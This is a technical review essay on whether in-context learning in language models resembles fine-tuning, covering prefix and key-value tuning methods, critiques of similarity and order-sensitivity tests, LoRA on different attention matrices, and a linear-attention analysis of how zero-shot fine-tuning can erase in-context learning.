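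Wang and colleagues report that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in large language models but still perform badly, so they doubt that fixed attention is the reason. They attribute the poor performance to the prefix and the question sharing one softmax, which means that a long prefix takes attention weight away from the question and a short prefix has little influence on a long question. With one training example per class, LLaMA2-7B-Chat reached 21.3% accuracy with prefix tuning and 67.4% with LoRA on tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of varied language tasks. On DBpedia, where the task is to sort encyclopaedia entries by topic, the figures were 61.3% and 90.1%.

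Their remedy, which resembles Chen and colleagues' bias, removes the prefix from the softmax and adds a separate term, φ(q)ᵀM, to the ordinary attention output, where φ transforms the query and M is a trainable matrix. With this change, accuracy rose to 71.2% on BIG-Bench and 92.7% on DBpedia. An earlier method, LLaMA-Adapter, also protects the question's attention weights. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, it computes a separate softmax over the prefix and uses a trained gate to control how much of the result to add. Real demonstrations share one softmax with the question, so the question's attention weights are not protected from them.

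Prefixes are also limited in the kind of task they can specify. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with any chance of heads from 0% to 100%. They then tried to adapt the networks to sequences each generated by one of two coins, with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads.

Suppose the first ten flips are all heads. The coin is then almost certainly the second one, so the chance of another head is 80%. A perfect predictor for coins of every kind would put it at 11/12, or 92%. A prefix of two heads and two tails would lower this prediction to 81%. But after just one head, the right answer is 68%, and the predictor would give only 57% with that prefix. Because a prefix acts as evidence, it can move the predictor towards one kind of coin but cannot restrict it to just two kinds.

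Genewein and colleagues found that tuning the weights could make the networks optimal on the two-coin task, but training a prefix could not, even though trained prefixes need not correspond to real coin flips. However, trained prefixes made even untrained transformers predict well in their experiments, so a prefix can do more than select a skill from pretraining, at least in a small network. Their weight-tuning methods included LoRA on all the attention matrices, so here too, tuning only W_K and W_V may not have the same advantage over prefixes.

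### Refining the keys and values of demonstrations

Trained prefixes usually start from random vectors or unrelated words. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-KV, which starts the prefix from the demonstrations instead. CT-KV runs the demonstrations through the model, saves their keys and values in every layer, and trains these by gradient descent so that the model predicts the demonstrations' labels. Before the first gradient step, the model is doing ordinary in-context learning.

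This training allows a shortcut, because the saved values already contain the labels the model is trained to predict. When the model predicts one demonstration's label, CT-KV therefore hides that demonstration's keys and values and drops some of the others at random. Without either safeguard, accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, fell from 43.7% to 40.2%, slightly below ordinary in-context learning.

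The table gives accuracy on four benchmarks, each with a different model. NLP-LR contains 26 language tasks, BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and ARC contains puzzles about coloured grids. Test-time training uses LoRA to train the weights while keeping other demonstrations in the prompt.

| Method | NLP-LR (GPT-2) | MMLU (Llama 3.2-3B) | BBH (Llama 3-8B) | ARC (Llama 3.2-1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
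| In-context learning | 35.6% | 41.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% |
| LoRA | 42.8% | 40.1% | 51.7% | 13.5% |
| Prefix tuning, as long as the demonstrations | 41.1% | 38.8% | 52.8% | 20.5% |
| Test-time training | 44.1% | 43.6% | 57.8% | 23.8% |
| CT-KV | 44.2% | 43.7% | 57.9% | 23.8% |
| Test-time training, then CT-KV | 47.6% | 44.1% | 58.2% | 25.8% |

CT-KV and the prefix in the third row train the same number of values in the same places, yet CT-KV did better on all four benchmarks. The difference must come from the starting point and the two safeguards. Removing both safeguards brought CT-KV down to 41.0% on NLP-LR and 51.4% on BBH, about the level of the prefix, so starting from the demonstrations' keys and values does not explain the gain on its own. CT-KV also helped larger models, raising Qwen3-32B from 63.1% to 69.1% on BBH, where a prefix of 32 vectors scored 56.4%.

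The last two rows help test whether changing the weights has the same effect as changing the context. If it does, adding CT-KV after test-time training should improve results little. It added 3.5 points on NLP-LR, but at most half a point on MMLU and BBH, which is within the variation between sets of demonstrations. Lu and colleagues call the two methods complementary, but the evidence for this is good only on some tasks. Test-time training also differs from key-value fine-tuning in keeping demonstrations in the prompt, so it can train the weights to make better use of them.

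Another method improves the stored keys and values without any training. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Forward Tuning Boosts In-Context Learning in Language Models*, took up Dai and colleagues' comparison with gradient descent and reasoned that one pass over the demonstrations might not be enough. Their method, Deep-Thinking, runs the demonstrations through the model several times. On each pass, the tokens attend to the keys and values stored from earlier passes as well as to the current ones. The method then updates the stored keys by the rule

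new stored keys = η · current keys + (1 − η) · old stored keys,

and updates the values in the same way. The number η resembles a learning rate, but the method computes no loss or gradient. With η at 0.01 and five passes, GPT-2 Large's average accuracy on five classification tasks rose from 41.8% to 64.7%, using the same randomly chosen demonstrations.

The gains were much smaller in stronger models. LLaMA2-7B rose from 78.9% to 80.8% on the five tasks and from 41.9% to 44.6% on MMLU. Repeated passes therefore seem to help most when a model makes poor use of the demonstrations on the first pass. The gains do not show that the model is descending a gradient. On later passes, the processing of an early demonstration may also draw on stored information about later ones, which the attention mask blocks in an ordinary prompt.

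Li and colleagues built their HiFICL method on the softmax mixture formula they had derived for demonstrations. They give each attention head eight trainable key-value pairs, as if the prompt contained eight extra tokens, and keep both the keys and the values low-rank to limit overfitting. They trained these pairs on 1,000 examples per task in two models that answer questions about images. On VQAv2, a standard test of this ability, Idefics2 scored 66.2% with eight real demonstrations, 69.1% with LoRA and 72.1% with HiFICL. LLaVA scored 68.2%, 70.1% and 74.7%, respectively.

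HiFICL also tests the mixture formula. When Li and colleagues removed the factor of 1 − λ, which reduces the question's own attention output, and just added the trained pairs' contribution, Idefics2's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 70.1%. So part of the benefit came from reducing the weight on the question's tokens. Key-value fine-tuning can have the same effect only if the prompt contains another token, such as a start token, that can receive that weight.

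The comparison with LoRA is the closest of these to key-value fine-tuning, because Li and colleagues applied LoRA to W_Q, W_K, W_V and the matrix that combines the heads' outputs. HiFICL beat LoRA with about an eighth as many trainable parameters. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their LoRA setting overfitted in some cases, especially when LLaVA wrote image captions, which may partly explain LoRA's lower scores. HiFICL's trained key-value pairs also did better than real demonstrations, probably because they drew on 1,000 examples instead of eight. The trained pairs take the same place in the attention formula as demonstrations do, but training may have given them quite different information.

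## Do the similarity and order tests show a shared mechanism?

Algebra doesn't show how closely key-value fine-tuning matches the effect of demonstrations in a real language model, so this has to be measured. Dai and colleagues found that the two methods changed predictions, attention outputs and attention scores in similar ways. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-weight model and six datasets, averaging over three random seeds. They got almost the same similarity values, 0.187 for attention outputs (0.186 in the original) and 0.435 for attention scores (0.442). The disagreement is about how much real similarity these numbers reflect.

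### Similarity that comes from the measure

Dai and colleagues rescaled each attention output to length 1 before measuring how the two methods had changed it. Deutch and colleagues show that this step can make unrelated changes look similar.

Call the zero-shot output z and let its length be 1. Suppose that demonstrations add a random vector r to it and that fine-tuning adds another random vector s, both of length √3. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular to one another and to z, so the dot products between z, r and s are all about zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, z + r and z + s both have length √(1 + 3) = 2, so rescaling halves them. The measured changes are then

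(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (z + s)/2 − z = (s − z)/2.

Both changes contain −z/2, although r and s are orthogonal. Their dot product is z · z/4 = 1/4, and each change has length 1, so their cosine is also 1/4. Without the rescaling, the changes would be r and s, with a cosine of 0.

The size of the effect depends on the size of the changes. If r and s were only as long as z, the cosine would be about 0.15. Dai and colleagues' random baseline could not reveal the problem, because a random change does not contain −z and therefore scores about zero.

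When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102. A cosine of 0.102 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, close to perpendicular. The score for Subj, the dataset of subjective and objective sentences, fell from 0.18 to 0.06.

The measure for attention scores has a different weakness because it compares the scores themselves, not the changes in them. Suppose the question has two tokens with zero-shot scores of (10, 0), and demonstrations change these to (10, 1). One fine-tuned model moves the scores further in the same direction, to (10, 5). Another moves them in a perpendicular direction, to (11, 0). The original measure gives 0.93 for the first model and 0.995 for the second, so the model that changed in the wrong direction looks more similar. Deutch and colleagues instead take the cosine between the two changes, which is 1 for the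 first model and 0 for the second. The average on this corrected measure was 0.267, an angle of about 75 degrees.

These scores are low for two methods that supposedly have the same effect in every layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found a closer match in their work on linear regression. They compared how a trained one-layer model and a gradient step each responded to small changes in the input, and the cosine reached 1. *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this their most important test because two linear models with a cosine of 1 must be the same up to a constant factor.

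### Untrained models as a baseline

A cosine of 0.1 or 0.27 is still above zero, so the two methods might share something. To test whether this similarity has anything to do with in-context learning, Deutch and colleagues took the same measurements in models that cannot learn from demonstrations. One had entirely random weights. The other kept the pretrained model's layer normalisation and its embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions, but had random weights everywhere else. In-context learning emerges only with pretraining, so any similarity in these models must come from the architecture, the text or the measure.

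The table gives the corrected scores after key-value fine-tuning. It leaves out AGNews, for which Deutch and colleagues give no untrained baseline.

| Dataset | Outputs: pretrained | Outputs: embeddings only | Outputs: random | Scores: pretrained | Scores: embeddings only | Scores: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
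| MR | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The random model matched or beat the pretrained one on similarity of attention outputs for every dataset except CB, so this similarity is not evidence that demonstrations work like fine-tuning.

Deutch and colleagues seem to overstate the result when they call it strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning mimics fine-tuning of the model itself. A measure that gives much the same score with and without in-context learning provides little evidence about the mechanism either way. The low scores themselves are better evidence against the idea, though Deutch and colleagues point out that their measures are based on the assumption that gradient descent takes place in every layer. If only some layers did something like it, the average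 score could still be low.

The attention scores are more mixed. The pretrained model scored well above the random model on SST-5 (0.31 against 0.05) and had smaller leads on Subj and SST-2. It was slightly behind on MR and level on CB. Deutch and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models have higher similarity scores than trained ones therefore does not hold for this measure. On some tasks, pretraining seems to make demonstrations and key-value fine-tuning redirect attention more similarly. Both may, for example, shift attention towards the words in a review that express an opinion, though they could do so through different mechanisms.

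### Information from higher layers

Deutch and colleagues also identify a difference in how information flows through the model, which they call layer causality. A prompt's effect on a layer depends only on the layers below it, because the model computes its layers in order. A layer's gradient also depends on the layers above it, because back-propagation starts from the loss at the top and works down.

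Gradient descent's update to one layer can depend on the weights in later layers. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ in the first layer and by w₂ in the second, with an input of 1 and a target of 3. If both weights are 1, the output is 1, which is too low, so gradient descent raises w₁. If w₂ is −1 instead, the output is −1, which is also too low, but raising w₁ would lower it further, so gradient descent reduces w₁. The effect of demonstrations on the first layer cannot depend on the second layer in this way, because the first layer produces its output before the second layer does anything.

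This makes an exact match with ordinary fine-tuning unlikely, but an approximate one is still possible. Pretraining adjusts all the layers together, so the lower layers may already respond to demonstrations in ways that suit the layers above them. According to work that Deutch and colleagues cite, a transformer can carry out the whole backward pass of a smaller transformer during its own forward pass, but they know of no evidence that real models do this. The problem hardly arises in the regression studies, because the gradients of their small internal models have a simple formula.

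Deutch and colleagues then tried a form of key-value fine-tuning that respects layer causality. After each layer's attention part, they applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the hidden state to get an early prediction of the next token. They used the loss on this prediction to update only that layer's W_K and W_V. The approach relies on earlier findings that hidden states partway through a model often predict the next token quite well.

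Layer-by-layer training raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of changes in attention scores from 0.267 to 0.336. On AGNews, however, both similarities fell, from 0.18 to 0.13 and from 0.50 to 0.43. For changes in attention scores, the pretrained model now had higher similarity than both untrained models on all five datasets with a baseline. For attention outputs, its similarity was still lower than that of the model with pretrained embeddings on MR and Subj.

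The gains from layer-by-layer training fit the idea that ordinary gradients carry information a prompt cannot use, but Deutch and colleagues have several doubts about them. Layer-by-layer training produced much larger gradients, and the larger updates may have accumulated across layers and raised the scores by themselves. They could not rule out such side effects and suspect that some occurred. They also reused Dai and colleagues' settings, such as the learning rate, without searching for better ones. The advantage also varied with depth, and ordinary training did substantially better for attention scores from layer 12 to layer 17.

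The comparison with untrained models is also uneven, because it uses layer-by-layer training for the pretrained model but ordinary training for the untrained one. Layer-by-layer training might raise an untrained model's scores too. Even the improved averages correspond to angles of about 80 and 70 degrees.

### How much agreement in answers to expect

Dai and colleagues' Rec2FTP measures the share of fine-tuning's corrections that demonstrations also make. It has a similar problem with its baseline, because a method that is usually right will make most of the same corrections whatever its mechanism. If demonstrations give 90% accuracy and their errors are unrelated to fine-tuning's, they should correct about 90% of the items that fine-tuning corrects. The table therefore shows Rec2FTP beside the in-context accuracy that Dai and colleagues report for the same model.

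| Dataset | 1.3B Rec2FTP | 1.3B in-context accuracy | 2.7B Rec2FTP | 2.7B in-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8% | 92.7% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| SST-5 | 66.7% | 45.0% | 71.6% | 46.5% |
| MR | 97.1% | 89.0% | 95.8% | 91.3% |
| Subj | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87.6% | 90.3% |
| AGNews | 83.1% | 79.2% | 84.4% | 80.3% |
| CB | 87.5% | 57.1% | 100.0% | 55.4% |
| Average | 85.6% | 75.5% | 89.4% | 76.5% |

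On SST-2, Subj and AGNews, the two figures are within about four points of each other, so Rec2FTP adds little to what accuracy alone would predict. Most of the gap in the averages comes from SST-5 and CB. CB has only 56 items, and fine-tuning got ten more of them right in the smaller model and eight more in the larger one. On SST-5, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.2 points, or about two items, so that score may rest on very few cases. The larger model's SST-5 score is harder to dismiss, because fine-tuning got about 35 more items right and demonstrations recovered far more of the items it corrected than their accuracy would suggest.

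Overall accuracy is not a perfect baseline either. Rec2FTP is measured on items that the model got wrong zero-shot, which may make them harder than average, but that fine-tuning got right, which may make them easier. A better baseline would be in-context accuracy on all the items the model got wrong zero-shot. The published results don't include this number, but for SST-2 in the smaller model it must be between 75% and 100%, so the Rec2FTP score of 91.8% could be above or below it.

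Even agreement well above the baseline could arise without a shared mechanism. If a zero-shot model predicts "negative" too often, any change that makes "positive" more likely will correct its predictions on many of the same reviews.

### Does the order of the examples matter equally?

If in-context learning and fine-tuning are equivalent, changing the order of the examples should have the same effect on both. Shen and colleagues formalise this argument by calling a training algorithm equivalent to in-context learning if, for any examples and any question, the model trained on the examples gives the same output for the question alone as the original model gives for the examples and question together. This must hold for every order of the examples, so reordering them must change both outputs by the same amount.

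Gradient descent in its basic form averages the loss over all the examples before each step, so their order has no effect. Because in-context learning does depend on order, Shen and colleagues conclude that the two cannot be equivalent.

Deutch and colleagues reply that training on one example at a time also depends on order, and that this is how Dai and colleagues trained. In the small linear layer used earlier to explain the dual form, training on the input (1, 2) and then on (2, 0) gives an output of 2.8 for the new input (3, 1), while training in the reverse order gives 3.2. A single step on the average of the two gradients gives 3.02 in either order. The formal argument therefore rules out averaging over the whole set of examples, but not the procedure that Dai and colleagues proposed.

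Shen and colleagues also measured how much the order of the examples mattered. They gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews demonstrations in ten random orders, and fine-tuned it on the same examples in the same orders. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the standard deviation of its probability across the ten orders, and added these up. They fine-tuned with gradient descent and two common variants, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a step after each small batch, and Adam, which also adapts the step size for each weight. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with any of the three. The result also held for Qwen-7B and GPT-J, and for batches of one, two and four examples.

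This is better evidence than the formal argument, because SGD and Adam can depend on order. But Shen and colleagues made 200 passes over the examples, whereas Dai and colleagues made one. With eight examples and a batch size of one, that is 1,600 steps instead of eight. Shen and colleagues first measured sensitivity to order after 20 passes and found that it fell as training continued. This makes sense, because a model that has seen every example many times should depend less on which came first. After a single pass, the model could be more sensitive than in any of these runs. It could also be less sensitive, because a model that has barely changed gives nearly the same output in any order.

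They also trained on the labels alone, while Dai and colleagues trained the model to predict all the text of each example. They did not test key-value fine-tuning. The experiment shows that fine-tuning to convergence depends less on the order of the examples than in-context learning does, but a single pass of fine-tuning on W_K and W_V would have to be tested separately.

It is also unclear how closely order sensitivity is tied to the mechanism that makes demonstrations useful. I2CL, which injects averaged vectors from the demonstrations, keeps most of the accuracy gain even though order cannot affect those vectors. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found a separate group of heads that suppress the most recent label. Heads like these could make a model sensitive to order without producing the benefit of demonstrations.

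Order still matters in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in *Order Matters*, including Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same demonstrations and 2.3 across different sets. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order (2.3 points) than to the choice of demonstrations (2.0). These effects are much smaller than the swings of tens of points they cite for GPT-3. The results support Shen and colleagues' premise that in-context learning depends on order, but Li, Wang and colleagues did not test the comparison with gradient descent, because they did not fine-tune the models.

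### Comparing the likeliest next tokens

Shen and colleagues also compared how the two methods change a model's predictions. They tested LLaMA-7B with one to eight demonstrations on AGNews, CB, SST-2 and RTE, another test of whether one statement follows from another. For each question, they counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens after in-context learning were also among the ten most likely after fine-tuning. A second measure also took the tokens' probabilities into account.

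Comparing two in-context runs that use the same demonstrations in different orders shows how much overlap to expect. Those runs had clearly more tokens in common than an in-context run and a fine-tuned model did. The gap was similar in models from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) to LLaMA-7B.

Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with each other, varying the learning rate and number of passes. Apart from models that had barely begun training, most pairs had little overlap. Two runs of gradient descent can therefore fail the same test that in-context learning fails, so low overlap with a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that in-context learning uses a different mechanism. Researchers could test this better by first finding fine-tuning settings that give consistent predictions, then checking whether in-context learning falls within their range.

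They repeated the comparison after training only W_V in one layer, chosen at random either from layers 16 to 20 or from the last four layers. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction places the small internal model in W_V, and Akyürek and colleagues' probe results suggested the upper layers. The gaps were about as large as after training the whole model. This is evidence against one simple guess about where an internal model might be, but Dai and colleagues trained far more weights, namely W_K and W_V in every layer.

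In-context learning was also more accurate in most cases, and it improved faster as demonstrations were added. With only one demonstration, some version of fine-tuning came close to it on every dataset, but the best version varied by dataset, and the two methods still differed in which tokens they made most likely.

Shen and colleagues attributed fine-tuning's poor results to overfitting. When they increased the number of training examples from 8 to 512, its accuracy rose from 42% to 69% on AGNews, from 39% to 72% on CB, from 49% to 75% on SST-2 and from 36% to 65% on RTE. They describe the results with 512 examples as comparable to those of in-context learning with far fewer. They could not test in-context learning with 512 demonstrations because LLaMA's context length was too short.

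A model that needs many times more examples is probably not using them in the same way. Shen and colleagues suggest that, with demonstrations, the model recognises the task and draws on what it has already learned. But they measured accuracy differently from Dai and colleagues, who considered only the possible labels. Shen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right label was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. If the right label was "positive", a model that gave it a higher probability than "negative" would still be wrong if it gave some other word a higher probability than either. Part of the benefit of more data may therefore come from learning which words can serve as answers.

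### Related tests on other models

No published study appears to have repeated the key-value comparison on a newer model with corrected measures and untrained baselines. *IA2* (2025) also uses cosine similarity to compare the activations of prompted and fine-tuned models, but it allows fine-tuning to change all four attention matrices.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studied a related form of in-context learning, in which the prompt contains eight of the model's own earlier answers to one input, each with a score, and asks for a better answer. The study compared how this prompt changed the log-probability of each of the eight answers with how one training step changed it. The training step used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was above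 0.45 for every combination of model and task, in Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 70 billion weights.

That is much higher than the scores for attention outputs, but it measures the final probabilities of eight answers, not the model's internal states. Training with REINFORCE favours high-scoring answers by design, and Kaneko and Baldwin found that the prompts did too. Any two methods that do this will have a positive cosine, whatever their mechanisms. A useful baseline would be a different method that favours high-scoring answers without computing gradients. An untrained model would be less useful because it could not use the scores.

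Another behavioural test gives some support to the link with gradient descent. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, tested whether surprising examples have a larger effect than expected ones, as they do in gradient descent, where a worse prediction usually leads to a larger update. They used pairs of sentence forms such as "Alice gave Bob a book" and "Alice gave a book to Bob". English speakers tend to reuse a form they have just encountered, especially when the verb rarely takes that form. Psychologists call this the inverse frequency effect, and some regard it as evidence that people learn from prediction errors.

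Zhou and colleagues either fine-tuned a model on one sentence or put the sentence in its prompt, then measured the probability of the same form in a new sentence with a different verb. Fine-tuning produced the effect reliably in GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 models. Prompting produced it to varying degrees, more strongly in larger models. They conclude that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case.

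That conclusion assumes that only error-driven learning can produce the effect. A model that infers which task a prompt contains can also respond more strongly to surprising examples. In the earlier example with two possible tasks, each demonstration of nationality multiplied the odds for that task by four. If nationality has a probability of 80%, another such demonstration raises it by 14 points, to 94%. A demonstration that favours occupation equally strongly lowers it by 30 points, to 50%. The surprising example has about twice the effect, although the model only updates the probabilities of tasks it has already learned and computes no gradient.

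## What changes when only the query, key or value weights are trained

Dai and colleagues trained W_K and W_V together and left W_Q fixed. Other researchers have trained the three matrices separately or in different combinations, which shows more clearly what each one contributes. Most measured only the trained model's task performance, but a few also tested whether it can still learn from demonstrations.

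### What each matrix can change

Training the query, key or value weights does not change the hidden states that enter a first-layer head. Suppose such a head gives two tokens attention weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and their values are 1 and 4, so its output is 3. Training only W_Q or W_K changes the attention weights but not the values. The output can move towards 1 or 4 but cannot reach 5, because it is always a weighted average of those two values.

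Training only W_V changes a layer's values but not its attention weights. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and values of 1 and 4. If training raises the second value to 7, the output rises from 3 to 5, but the second token still counts twice as much as the first. Attention weights in later layers can change, because the hidden states they are computed from change.

W_Q and W_K affect the attention scores only through their product, but training one is not the same as training the other. In GPT-3, each head computes a query of 128 numbers from a hidden state of 12,288. With W_Q fixed, the scores can depend on only those 128 features of the current token, and training W_K changes which other tokens match them. Training W_Q with W_K fixed changes the current token's query, and so which of the unchanged keys it matches.

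### LoRA and (IA)³

Most of the comparisons use LoRA, which makes it cheap to train one chosen matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep the original matrix W₀ fixed and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r is the rank. One layer's W_V in GPT-3 has 12,288 × 12,288 entries, or about 151 million. With r = 8, A and B together have fewer than 200,000. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, one can add BA to W₀, and the finished model runs as fast as before.

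A low-rank update limits how training can change the values. With r = 1 on W_V, training can shift all tokens' value vectors only along the same direction, though by a different amount for each token.

(IA)³ trains even fewer numbers. It multiplies each entry of a key, a value and the feed-forward part's intermediate vector by a trained factor, which starts at 1. If the key is (2, 5) and the factors are 1 and 0.2, the new key is (2, 1). Multiplying one entry of every key by 0.2 has the same effect as multiplying the corresponding row of W_K by 0.2, so the attention half of (IA)³ is a very restricted form of key-value fine-tuning. It can strengthen or weaken features that the keys and values already contain, but it cannot add new ones. Because (IA)³ also changes the feed-forward part, good results with it do not show what training W_K and W_V alone can do.

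### Task accuracy with different matrices

Hu and colleagues trained different combinations of GPT-3's attention matrices, with a limit of about 18 million trainable parameters. That limit allows updates of rank 8 to one type of matrix, rank 4 to two types or rank 2 to all four. On WikiSQL, where the model turns a question in English into a database query, training the query and value matrices gave 73.7% accuracy, and training the query and key matrices gave 71.4%. Training all four types, including the one that combines the heads' outputs, also gave 73.7%. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, accuracy barely varied, at 91.3% for both pairs and 91.7% for all four.

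Training only W_Q or only W_K did significantly worse. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* that training W_V alone did better than either on WikiSQL and about as well as training all four matrices. Even at rank 64, training W_Q alone scored 70.0% on WikiSQL, while training W_Q and W_V together at rank 1 scored 73.4% with a thirty-second as many trainable parameters.

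*Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison on newer and smaller models. It gives every matrix the same rank, so a pair of matrices has twice as many trainable weights as a single one. But it tests several ranks, which allows a fairer comparison between one matrix at rank 8 and two at rank 4. The table shows this comparison for RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight model trained to fill in missing words. In the QQP task, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing.

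| Matrices trained | Rank | SST-2 | QQP | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 8 | 91.4% | 81.2% | 74.9% |
| W_K | 8 | 90.6% | 80.6% | 73.3% |
| W_V | 8 | 91.8% | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| W_Q and W_K | 4 | 91.9% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| W_Q and W_V | 4 | 92.0% | 83.8% | 82.0% |

On SST-2, it hardly matters which weight matrix is trained. On MultiNLI, training W_V works much better than training W_Q or W_K with the same budget. The gap was larger in Llama 3.1-8B, where rank-8 training on MultiNLI gave 66.0% accuracy with W_K, 80.2% with W_Q and 86.2% with W_V. Training W_Q and W_V together gave 87.1%, and adding W_K did not improve on that.

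Neither comparison pairs W_K with W_V, so neither tests Dai and colleagues' choice directly. But the results suggest that most of the effect of key-value fine-tuning comes from training W_V. Yao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to train two matrices instead of three. They prove an upper bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with the square root of the number of trainable parameters. Leaving out one of three equal-sized matrices lowers the bound by about 18%. But the bound depends only on the matrices' sizes, so it would be the same for W_K and W_V as for W_Q and W_V.

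The learning rate also matters. In a simplified model, Yao and colleagues show that a step on the weights behind the attention scores changes the output more as the network gets wider, so those weights need a smaller learning rate than W_V. They trained W_Q and W_V in RoBERTa-base using LoRA and set W_V's learning rate to eight times W_Q's. Accuracy on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, was 90.0%, compared with 86.0% for LoRA on all three matrices with a single rate. But when they used the same ratio and trained W_Q and W_V in full instead of through LoRA, accuracy on QNLI, another inference test, fell to 50.5%, about what guessing would give. Dai and colleagues used one learning rate for W_K and W_V, so part of the gap they found between fine-tuning and in-context learning may come from that setting.

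These comparisons all leave the feed-forward weights fixed. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) cites later work to support the claim that LoRA performs best when applied to every weight matrix. This doesn't establish whether the feed-forward weights matter more than the attention weights, because adding the feed-forward weights at the same rank also increases the number of trained parameters.

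### How zero-shot training can destroy in-context learning

Lee and colleagues studied how fine-tuning a model for zero-shot use affects its ability to learn from demonstrations. They used one layer of linear attention on linear regression, where they could work out the best weights exactly. Each demonstration is a token (1, x, y), and the question's token is (1, x, 0) because its label is unknown. The layer multiplies a value by a score for every token, including the question's own, and predicts the average of these products.

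The layer is pretrained on prompts from many tasks, each with its own hidden weights. If these prompts are very long and the inputs vary equally in all directions, the best value is the label y, and the best score is the dot product between the token's input and the question's input. The pretrained layer then adds up the labels, weighting each by its input's similarity to the question's input, as one gradient step from zero does. Without demonstrations, the only value is the question's own, which is 0, so the layer always predicts 0.

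Fine-tuning then aims to improve zero-shot predictions on one target task, y = t · x plus noise. Lee and colleagues compare the pretrained layer with three fine-tuned versions. The first trains all the attention weights on questions without demonstrations. The second trains only W_V on the same questions. The third also trains only W_V, but adds a loss on prompts with demonstrations from the target task.

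The table gives the errors after subtracting the unavoidable noise, scaled so that always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The errors with demonstrations are limits for very long prompts. Each input has d numbers, and the decimals are for d = 10. In the opposite task, the hidden weights are −t.

| Training | Target task, zero-shot | Target task, with demonstrations | Opposite task, with demonstrations |
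|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights, zero-shot loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| W_V, zero-shot loss | 2/(d + 4) = 0.143 | 1/(d + 4)² = 0.005 | 1/(d + 4)² = 0.005 |
| W_V, both losses | 2/(d + 4) = 0.143 | 0 | 4/(d + 4)² = 0.020 |

After all the weights are trained for zero-shot prediction, the layer no longer needs demonstrations, and adding them makes its predictions much worse. Lee and colleagues find a family of optimal zero-shot solutions. The simplest uses the constant 1 in each token to give every token the same score, and makes the value t · x + y. For a question alone, y is 0 and the prediction is t · x, which is exactly right. But the layer no longer compares inputs, so any demonstrations enter the average with full weight, however little they resemble the question.

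Suppose t is 2 and the question is 3. Without demonstrations, the layer correctly predicts 6. A correct demonstration with input −1 and label −2 has the value 2 · (−1) − 2 = −4, so adding it changes the prediction to 1, the average of 6 and −4. With many demonstrations, positive and negative inputs cancel out and the prediction approaches 0 for every question, even on the task the layer was trained for.

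If only W_V changes, the scores still measure similarity. The best new value is y + t · x/(d + 4), or y + t · x/14 for d = 10. Zero-shot, the score is the dot product of the question's input with itself, so the prediction is t · x multiplied by |x|²/14, where |x|² is the sum of the squared entries of x. The prediction is correct only when |x|² is 14, but |x|² varies from question to question and averages 10, which leaves an error of 2/14. The earlier algebra for linear attention had the same problem, with a zero-shot output that grew with the cube of the question's size.

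With many demonstrations, the value-trained layer predicts the right answer for the task in the prompt plus t · x/14. The extra term is left over from fine-tuning and gives a squared error of 1/196, or about 0.005, on every task. Adding the loss on prompts with demonstrations scales the labels' contribution by 13/14. On the target task, this contribution and the 1/14 from fine-tuning add up to 1, so the prediction is correct. On the opposite task they partly cancel, so the prediction is 12/14 of what it should be and the error rises to (2/14)², or about 0.020.

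The limits overstate how much demonstrations help in short prompts. With d = 10 and no noise, the pretrained layer needs more than nine demonstrations to beat its zero-shot prediction of 0. With 20 demonstrations, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an error of 0.50, well above the 0.143 that value training achieves without any.

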